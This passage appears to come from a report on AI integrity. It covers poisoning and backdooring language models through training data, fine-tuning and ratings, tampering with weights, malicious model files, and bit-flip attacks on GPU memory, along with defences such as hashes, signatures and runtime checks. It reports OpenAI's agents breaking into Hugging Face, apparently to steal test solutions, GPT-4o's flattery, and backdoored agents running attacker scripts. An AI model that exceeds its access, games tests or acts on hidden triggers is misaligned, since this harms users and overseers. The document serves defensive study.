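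The limit holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. Training raises the probability of whatever text follows a given context, so a few hundred pages with a false helpline number make that number likelier for everyone who asks, and a tester who asks for it can notice. A backdoor is harder to find because it appears only when the prompt contains a chosen input, the trigger. If t is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, then:

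overall rate = t × (rate with the trigger) + (1 − t) × (rate without it)

An attacker who knows the trigger can make the model misbehave with a single prompt. If the trigger appears in one in a billion ordinary prompts and always works, a tester who doesn't know it would need to try about three billion ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

### The 250-document experiment

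Earlier studies of poisoning in a model's initial training assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights, that would be about 260 million tokens, which few attackers could place on the web unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

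The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times with different random starting points, which made 72 models.

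A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and hundreds of randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into a chatbot.

The researchers measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They had each model continue 300 test passages, once with the trigger and once without, and compared the two sets of output. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text was noticeably degraded.

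With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the rise in perplexity exceeded 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each standard dataset gives their share:

| Model weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
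| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

About one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training data was poisoned. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. A plausible reason is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so they include no examples that contradict the poisoned ones. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn something.

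### Testing whether the number or the share matters

Full training runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other conditions on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from one of these copies with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after three invented Latin words. They measured how often the attack succeeded, how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English after a similar but incorrect phrase.

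The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share. When the researchers packed the examples into a few batches (a batch is the group of examples behind one adjustment of the weights), the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour. They suspect that it has to adjust several times in a row. The stage of training made little difference. Four fully poisoned batches were enough whether the model was a quarter of the way through its training or almost finished.

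Poisoning barely changed the model's scores on standard tests. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the original model answered 75.8% of questions correctly and the backdoored model 75.6%. The backdoored model at first also reacted to some phrases that resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data soon corrected this. A backdoor planted early in training is therefore harder to discover by accident.

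The same pattern held for fine-tuning. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch to German through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted this curve to the results, where n is the total number of examples and k the number of poisoned ones:

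success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

By this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about five more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same range, so the curve is a poor guide to datasets far outside it.

The experiment was limited to models of up to 13 billion weights, which is modest by current standards, and to the simple behaviours of writing gibberish or changing language. Souly and colleagues also did not show that their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a small test of this, they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

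### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous behaviour and checked whether it survived the training that follows a model's initial training. They worked with agents, models that act on a computer as well as write text. Their backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The agent's response was fixed, but the attacker could change the script at any time and so keep control over what happened on the user's machine. Their largest model had only 4 billion weights, so they left the question of size open.

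Researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then trained each model further on clean data, using fine-tuning, training on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They tested two triggers. One was a string of ten rare Japanese punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant on a page that the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request from someone who works with Anthropic's files.

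For each test prompt the researchers ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if it tried to run the malicious command at least once. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the fully trained agents gave these results:

| Model weights | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

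These figures count 32 attempts together, so they are higher than the risk from a single request. If the attempts are independent, a rate of 92.7% implies that a single attempt succeeds on average at least about 8% of the time, which is still serious for software that people use all day.

How the poisoned documents were written made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others, written as manuals or software change notes, stated that the command belongs with such a path. For the largest model and the file path, the imitated conversations gave 3.2% and the plain statements 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. The plain statements are also harder to filter out because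 they look like ordinary technical writing.

On ordinary command-line tests, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command, and they averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Testing right after initial training would also have revealed little of the backdoor, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation.

These results don't show that 250 documents are enough for such an attack, because the main runs poisoned 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens in about half a million short documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. That is ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, but a similar number of tokens, about 500,000. A complicated behaviour that has to survive further training seems to need far more poison than a simple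 one. The success rate rose from small to large models, which is a reason for concern about commercial ones, but nobody has published such a test at their scale.

### Whether poisoned text reaches the corpus

In both experiments the researchers put the poison straight into the dataset. A real attacker has to get it past a crawler and several filters first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments that an automated program posts on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

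P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(crawler keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

To avoid harming real sites, the researchers simulated posting the comments. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets. They replaced some of the real comments with their own text, and 71.9% of it survived when software extracted the text from the pages. Only 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives an estimate that about 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the training set.

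At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages, which an automated program could manage. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the number of tokens matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus, which would take more than six million attempts. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the researchers' test, rewriting removed gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of false claims in natural language survived.

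Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on question-and-answer comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave the attacker's preferred answer the higher probability. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison and 71.5% of the time when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this 19-point difference to 2.6 points, and it removed more of the effect from larger models than from smaller ones.

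This appears to contradict the agent experiment, in which larger models kept more of the backdoor, but the two studies planted different things. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can change a preference between two aircraft makers because that preference affects ordinary answers. A command tied to a particular file path has nothing to do with those conversations. That would explain the difference, but neither team tested this explanation.

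Some people are already publishing text designed to spoil training data. Poison Fountain, a service that website owners can add to their sites, answers AI crawlers with newly generated code and prose containing deliberate errors. Other tools, called tarpits, trap crawlers in endless mazes of nonsense pages to waste their time. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of these tools between January and June 2026. They also found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes in FineWeb, a widely used training set.

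Only 14 of the 564 documents came from Poison Fountain, and their errors don't all push a model in the same direction, so they are far from a working backdoor. The researchers did not train a model on the output, and operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they collect. The discovery in FineWeb confirms that such pages can get from the web into a training dataset.

### Fine-tuning data

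Companies often buy fine-tuning examples from contractors, so an attacker might be one of the people writing them. An intruder who can copy a supplier's files, as one did at Mercor, may also be able to change them.

An attacker can poison training data without including harmful answers that a content filter could find. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) describes an attack that takes harmful requests the model normally refuses, adds the same arbitrary word to the end of each, and gives the single word "Sure" as the answer. The attack mixes these with harmless examples and with other harmful requests that the model properly refused. About 50 poisoned examples were enough to make models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights answer "Sure" almost every time the added word appeared. On new harmful requests with that word, the open-weight models often went on to give the harmful answer,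 in up to about 80% of cases. GPT-3.5 usually wrote "Sure" and stopped.

A filter that looks for harmful replies would miss a dangerous question answered with "Sure". A check on pairs of questions and answers might catch it, because that answer is suspicious in a dataset meant to teach refusal.

Checking each batch of training data separately can miss a batch that changes a chatbot's answers only when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time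 when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

Their explanation is that the lists alone give the model no way to tell whether the German belongs to the number task or to the name. The clean lists supply the contrast. They describe this with a simple formula for the fraction L of the hidden trait that the trigger brings out, where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones:

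L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c are constants. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), the result is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones.

The effect can also occur without one model copying another. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on answers that gave Michael outdated bird names, it seldom wrote like a 19th-century author. It did so more often after they added answers that gave other people modern bird names. But they fine-tuned only small models and chose clean data that suited the effect, and general instruction data produced little or none of it. Even so, the result gives providers a reason to test a model trained on the whole mixture, because a harmless result from one supplier's data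 doesn't guarantee that the combination is harmless.

### Ratings and chats

Users can also poison a chatbot if the provider trains on their chats or ratings. They can normally rate the chatbot's replies but not write them, which seems to limit the harm. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) worked around this limit in *LLM Hypnosis* by telling the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers, one true and one false. They rated the false answer positively whenever it came up, then trained the model on these ratings together with ordinary ones.

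In the main experiment, the researchers poisoned 200 of 2,000 examples. They made up an animal called a "wag" and tested an open model with 7 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about it. The share of false answers rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a Wag?". In the test with false financial news, even when the researchers diluted 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

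Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in conversation. When asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model mostly answered as it had before the attack. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The attack was more effective with insecure code, making the model leave out a check that protects web connections in 60% of open-ended programming answers. The model could already write both versions, so the ratings only had to make the insecure one more likely. The effect was much smaller with a different training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

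Hillel and colleagues tested open models and could not assess the safeguards that commercial providers use. A provider could reasonably limit how much one account's ratings count and discard ratings of replies whose wording the prompt dictated. Neither measure would stop an attacker with many accounts and more varied prompts. Some organisations can obtain thousands of fake accounts, as the distillation campaigns against Anthropic showed.

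### Corruption without an attacker

The best-known accidental case also involved ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users had honestly rated the replies they liked, and training on those ratings produced a model that told people what they wanted to hear. NIST's definition of integrity hardly covers this, since nobody altered a file without authority, but the chatbot's answers still became less reliable.

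Ordinary errors in collected text are much more common. Zhang and colleagues examined Python programs that use the standard library and found references to nonexistent parts of it in 3.4% of those from Poison Fountain and 3.8% of those in a sample of real code. The Nepenthes page in FineWeb may also count as an accident, since its operator wanted to slow down crawlers. It added a sentence about the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch" to the training set. Scattered nonsense of this kind does much less damage per page than a consistent message. In experiments, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the general loss of quality from random text depends on both the model's size and how far training has progressed.

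### Source lists and hashes

A developer who records where each document came from can favour known publishers, exclude doubtful sites and find every document from a source that later turns out to be bad. But a trusted site can still contain text written by an attacker. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and a reputable newspaper may let anyone post comments. Graf and colleagues therefore recommend removing comments before training or filtering them separately, and trusting pages less if anyone can post on them without an account.

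Cryptographic hashes can be used to detect changes to the data after collection. The developer calculates a hash of each document on arrival, stores the hashes somewhere safe, and checks the files against them before training. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash, so the check detects tampering by an intruder or corruption by a faulty disk.

Hashes help most with datasets that are lists of links, because the page behind a link can change after the dataset's author has checked it. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier research in which an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired web domains. If the author publishes a hash with each link, anyone who downloads a replaced file can see that it doesn't match the hash.

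A hash can't show whether the text was true or harmless when the developer collected it. A list of hashes of known bad documents doesn't help against Poison Fountain either, because it writes a new text for every request. All 14 of its pages in Common Crawl were different.

Comparing copies of a page from different dates could reveal recently added comments. But developers remove near-identical pages, which can make this comparison harder. The pipeline for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, keeps the most recent copy in each group. If an attacker republishes an old article with one sentence changed, the pipeline could keep the altered version and discard the original.

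### Filters

A modern training corpus is too large for any team of people to read. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 245 billion web pages, of which 97 billion remained after software removed exact copies. Reading those 97 billion at one page per second would take about 3,000 years.

Automatic filters mainly check whether a page looks like good writing. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the public filters that the developers of StarCoder2, a programming model, had used. About two-thirds of the code was defective, yet 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the prose passed, depending on the filter. The strict filters rejected prose because it looked like technical documentation, not because it was poisoned, and they rejected genuine documentation at similar or higher rates. For one rebuilt tarpit,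 ending each paragraph with a full stop raised the share that passed FineWeb's filter from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Better filters would still have to balance catching poisoned pages against keeping good ones. If a filter caught 99% of poisoned pages, an attacker could make up for it by publishing 100 times as many. If it also rejected 1% of good pages, a corpus of 97 billion pages would lose 970 million. Filters work better against an attacker who has to write each document by hand than against one who can generate them. They are also less effective for languages with little text online, where an attacker needs fewer pages to account for a large share of it.

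When developers publish their filters, attackers can test ways to get past them, but outsiders can also check the filtered data. That is how researchers could find the Nepenthes page in FineWeb. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial chatbot can search its training data this way.

### Testing for triggers

Behavioural testing works well against poisoning that changes the answers all users get. A provider can keep a fixed set of questions, ask each one many times before every release, and investigate any change in how often each answer appears. This would probably have caught the false helpline number if the set had included a question about the bank.

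To find a backdoor by testing a chatbot, the tester has to guess the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ possible three-word phrases, and trying a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years. Researchers have developed methods that search a model for likely triggers or flag strange words in prompts. Flagging strange words raises false alarms, because real users type strange things too, and it would miss a trigger that fits the request, such as a relevant file path.

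When a chatbot can act, its provider can restrict harmful actions without recognising the trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with few permissions, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures would stop a downloaded script but not a false answer about a medicine, which looks like any other reply.

### Training again

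A provider that knows its model is poisoned can try training it further on clean data. This weakened the simple backdoors in Pythia and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the agents' backdoor survived a complete course of clean training. If the backdoor persists, or nobody can tell whether it is gone, the provider has to remove the poisoned documents and train again. That requires an unaltered copy of the rest of the data and good enough records of where the documents came from to identify the poisoned ones.

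The cost of undoing the tampering depends on where the poisoned data entered. If it came through ratings or fine-tuning examples, the provider can return to the version before that step, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and repeat only the later training. If it came through the web corpus, it affects every later version, and the provider has to pay for the initial training again. A hash check can confirm that the files are the same ones the developer collected, but the retrained model will still learn from any poisoned pages that haven't been identified.

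## How can weights change after training, and how is a change detected?

Data poisoning gives a model bad weights during training, but a properly trained model can also go wrong afterwards. Someone can alter the weights file in storage or in transit between companies. The weights can also change in memory while the model is running. The provider can run a different model from the one it names, or run the right model incorrectly. Anyone who has the original weights file can check a copy against it, but a chatbot's customer usually sees only the replies.

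### Hashes and signatures

Users can detect changes to a weights file with a cryptographic hash, as with training data, by comparing the hash of their downloaded copy with the one the publisher announced. With a 256-bit hash, a common length, the chance that an altered file happens to have the same hash is about one in 10⁷⁷. A large model comes as many files, including the weights, settings and list of tokens, so the publisher normally lists all their hashes in one document, called a manifest.

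A hash on a download page doesn't help much if an attacker controls the page, because the attacker can replace the hash along with the file. To prevent this, the publisher can sign the manifest with a private key. The user's software checks the signature with the publisher's public key, then checks every file against the manifest. If the user got the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, the software will reject a manifest that was altered without the private key.

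In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA advised companies that run open-weight models to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A company should first confirm that it has the file the developer published, then test how the model behaves. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Checking the file first makes sense because behavioural tests are poor at finding backdoors, while a hash check detects an altered file without prompting the model.

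A valid signature shows only that the files haven't changed since someone with the private key signed them. The signature is still valid if an attacker altered the weights before the publisher signed them, if an attacker stole the key and signed altered weights, or if the publisher is dishonest. A signature also gives little information about how the model was made. Cisco's *Models Don’t Have Passports* (2026) points out that the publisher's name doesn't identify everything that went into a model, and suggests that buyers could require a "bill of materials" listing its components.

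A failed hash check is also hard to interpret. Many people run compressed copies of open models, with the weights rounded to save memory. A compressed copy has a completely different hash from the original, and so does a copy with a backdoor, so a user can't tell the two apart by comparing them with the original's hash. The user has to trust whoever made the compressed copy, or compress the original themselves.

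### How little an attacker has to change

Anyone who can download an open-weight model can fine-tune it and upload the result. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. When the researchers ran the altered model through OpenAI's programming tool Codex CLI, the model disclosed a project's credentials when its input contained the trigger. They concluded that almost nothing companies run today would detect the backdoor.

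This kind of attack is cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a July 2026 test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, who made a model reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on the user's machine. She needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five models, with a small fine-tuning run for each. The backdoor's trigger was a concept that the model had to recognise from many small cues, so a defender can't find it by searching for a suspicious word.

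A signature from Alibaba would expose a backdoored copy passed off as Alibaba's own model. It wouldn't help a user who knowingly downloaded an "improved" version from a stranger, because nobody expects that file to match the original.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, showed how small the altered part of a model can be. Some newer models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values. As the model reads, it uses the latest few tokens to look up entries in the table. Other weights transform each entry, and a "gate" controls how strongly it affects the rest of the calculation. The researchers attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, 51 billion of them in the table. They left the table unchanged and retrained only the 32.8 million weights that process its entries, or 0.019% of the model.

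They trained the model to comply with harmful requests if the prompt contained a meaningless string of letters and digits, and otherwise to behave as before. They did this separately for two standard collections of harmful requests, and tested each version on requests it hadn't seen in training. The table gives the share of requests for which the model produced harmful content:

| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
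|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model looked slightly safer than the original on HarmBench, by a difference of about one request. It scored 84% on 100 ordinary factual questions, compared with 87% for the original, a drop that someone running a routine test could easily dismiss as noise.

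The researchers also tested how the backdoor worked in a much smaller model, with 14.2 million weights. It succeeded on 96.6% of prompts with the trigger. When they closed the memory's gates while the model processed the trigger, the rate fell to 0.32%, even though the trigger was still in the prompt. The backdoor therefore depended on the memory. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the large model.

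Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a model's files against a signed manifest before loading them. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. Checking only the memory table would have missed the attack, as would checking only the rest of the model. Like any signature check, the program can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

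### Downloads that attack the computer

A model download can be dangerous even if its weights are fine. Developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can run arbitrary code when loaded. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) cites a scan of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts of this kind.

In May 2026 a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details, topped Hugging Face's trending list. Its publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a loading script that installed a program on Windows computers to steal passwords, screenshots and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number. Researchers then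 found six more model pages with a similar script.

Popularity was a poor sign of safety here. If OpenAI had signed its model and users had known to check the signature against its public key, the download would have failed the check. The check also has to cover the scripts, because the weights could be an exact copy of the original.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Because so many people download models from Hugging Face, an intruder who could change files there could reach a very large number of chatbots at once. OpenAI's agents were inside part of Hugging Face's systems from 9 to 13 July 2026. They got in with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws to run code on a machine that processed datasets. From there they collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of machines.

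When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small hosted apps. The agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean.

The company's later investigation supported this. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it found no unauthorised change that had reached users through its software, and no sign that the intruders had written to a database from the machines it examined. Dubach adds that these findings are limited. Finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruders couldn't have published one.

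The agents' apparent motive is also evidence against tampering. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and believes they were trying to steal the solutions to a test they were taking. Changing other people's models wouldn't have helped them do that.

Most of the detailed public evidence came from Hugging Face. By late July it had published a 23-page report and OpenAI only seven bullet points, a disparity Forlini (2026) criticised in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. A user who wants more certainty about one model can compare its current hash with one recorded before 9 July. A signature is better if the developer keeps the private key off the platform, because even an intruder with full control of Hugging Face couldn't forge it.

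### What one wrong bit can do

A hash check covers the weights file on disk, but the provider's machines copy the weights into memory to run the model. There, cosmic radiation, electrical interference or a deliberate attack can flip a bit in a weight from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

In the common 32-bit format, the first bit is the sign s, the next eight form a whole number e called the exponent, and the last 23 form a fraction f between 0 and 1. For ordinary numbers, the value is:

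value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f)

For the number 0.5, e is 126 and f is 0. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises e to 254 and turns 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by only about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and flipping the sign bit gives −0.5. For 1.5, e is 127, so flipping the top exponent bit raises it to 255. The format reserves that exponent for infinity and for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation, and 1.5 becomes "not a number".

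Inference mostly multiplies weights by other numbers and adds up the results. One enormous value far outweighs the other terms in its sum, and the wrong total then goes into later calculations. "Not a number" is worse, because any sum that includes it is also "not a number". But most random flips hit less important bits. In a 32-bit weight, only one bit is the top exponent bit, while 23 are in the fraction, where a flip changes the value by at most 50%.

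Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, looked for bit flips that leave a chatbot fluent but wrong, which are harder to notice than flips that break it. They studied the shared cache of prompt calculations, which is separate from the weights. One error in it can affect many users whose prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions.

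Researchers ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, with the random choice of tokens switched off so that the same prompt always gave the same reply. In 60 trials with no bits flipped, every reply matched exactly. They then used software to flip single bits in the cache over 2,400 trials. Each cached number had 16 bits: a sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. For 13 of the 16 positions, fewer than 1% of flips made the replies collapse into nonsense. Usually some of the replies changed but still read naturally. In one reply, a list of example atoms changed from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". About 72% of the collapses came from flips of the top exponent bit.

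The error affected only requests that used the damaged part of the cache. Across 24,000 later requests on two models, it persisted for as long as the damaged entry stayed in the cache. A checksum, a short number calculated from the cached data and checked before each reuse, can catch any single flipped bit with negligible loss of speed.

The experiment measures the damage an attacker could do by flipping exactly the bit they choose. Nobody has shown a physical attack that can hit a particular part of this cache.

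### Attacks on graphics processor memory

Attackers can flip bits on some hardware with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows, and a program that reads certain rows fast enough can make charge leak from neighbouring rows. The attacker only needs to run a program on the machine and doesn't need physical access to it.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) with GDDR6 memory that is found in workstations and some cloud services. An ordinary user's program flipped bits in the tables that keep each program in its own part of the memory, and could then read and change everything stored on the GPU. The researchers used this access to alter a single instruction in a mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of machine-learning models from as much as 80% to 0%.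 They also showed that the attack could leak a language model's weights.

In that experiment the weights were correct on disk and in memory, but the code that used them was wrong, so checking only the weights would not have detected the problem.

The attack depends on the hardware and its settings. The GPU's error-correcting memory, which can repair flipped bits, was switched off. The researchers found two cloud providers that leave it off by default on this GPU or the similar A4000, since error correction can slow the machine by up to 10% and takes up 6% of the memory. Large chatbots usually run on server GPUs with a different type of memory (HBM), on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer when the paper appeared. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, so HBM can't be assumed safe.

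Flipping bits can also make a model more expensive to run instead of less accurate. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a few of these sub-networks largely control when a reply ends. Switching off fewer than four on average, across four models, made replies about 60 times as long, and most ran until they hit the limit of 1,024 tokens. Flipping certain bits in the router had a similar effect. The replies largely kept their meaning, so a customer who pays by the token might notice a higher bill before noticing anything wrong with the replies.

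### Error-correcting memory and runtime checks

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside each group of data bits. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but it may miss or wrongly repair three or more. It also can't protect against a program that has permission to write to the memory, because the hardware calculates new extra bits for whatever the program writes. Turning it on is still a good first step, since most accidental faults involve a single bit.

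A provider could also hash the weights in memory repeatedly, but at 10 gigabytes per second, hashing a terabyte takes 100 seconds, too long to do before each reply. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quicker check that uses the model itself. Before the service starts, an engineer feeds the model a fixed test input of about 200 tokens and saves the numbers that the last layer produces just before the model picks a token. After each user's prompt, the program runs the same input again and compares the numbers. If they differ at all, something has changed, and the program holds back the reply.

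The program then clears the cache and repeats the test, in case the error was there. If the numbers are still wrong, it tests each layer separately, finds the rows and columns containing the damaged weights, and recalculates the original values from a small store of spare data. This store takes up 1.9% to 5% of the memory the model uses and can restore up to 50 weights per layer. The repair was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model.

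The check caught more than 94% of single flipped bits and nearly all cases where several bits flipped, and it slowed the models by about 1% to 7.7%. On a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, it caught over 97% of 500,000 random single flips. Running the same test again wouldn't find the flips it missed, because the input and the damaged weights would be the same, but a different test input might.

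Tahmasivand and colleagues say the check needn't run after every prompt to stop a Rowhammer attack, because these attacks are slow. They cite an experiment that took about 30 hours to produce one useful bit flip in a section of GPU memory. A check every few minutes would leave the attacker little time to use the damaged model, but some wrong replies would get through before the check ran. The method also works only if the test itself is intact. An attacker who controls the whole GPU memory, as in *GPUBreach*, could tamper with the test or its saved answers, unless the provider keeps them on another machine.

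### When the service isn't what it claims to be

Even if the weights are intact, the provider decides which weights to run, how heavily to compress them and what to charge. Zhou and colleagues call the customer's side of this "service integrity" and define it formally. Let M* be the model the customer contracted for and S the system that actually replies. For every prompt x in the customer's workload:

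D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, S(x) and M*(x) are the probabilities of all possible replies, including any reasoning that the customer doesn't see. D measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest difference the contract allows. The allowance is necessary because the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware. In the second condition, c is the bill, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, and π is the published price formula.

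A provider breaks the first condition if it secretly swaps in a cheaper model, compresses the weights too far or pads the hidden reasoning with useless tokens. It breaks the second if it overcounts. The definition doesn't require intent, so an honest mistake is also a violation.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of language model services, published from 2020 to 2026. Their counts show how little research exists on this problem:

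- 53 studies dealt with whether models follow their rules, for example under jailbreaks, while seven dealt with service integrity.
- Of the 70 studies of attacks or measurements, six treated the provider or a reseller as the adversary. Only two of those examined providers that misreport what they serve.
- Five studies covered attacks through the supply chain, such as malicious model files, and none of the 50 defences addressed them.

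The jailbreak papers are only a sample of the literature, so the true imbalance is probably larger. The sample also leaves out some recent work.

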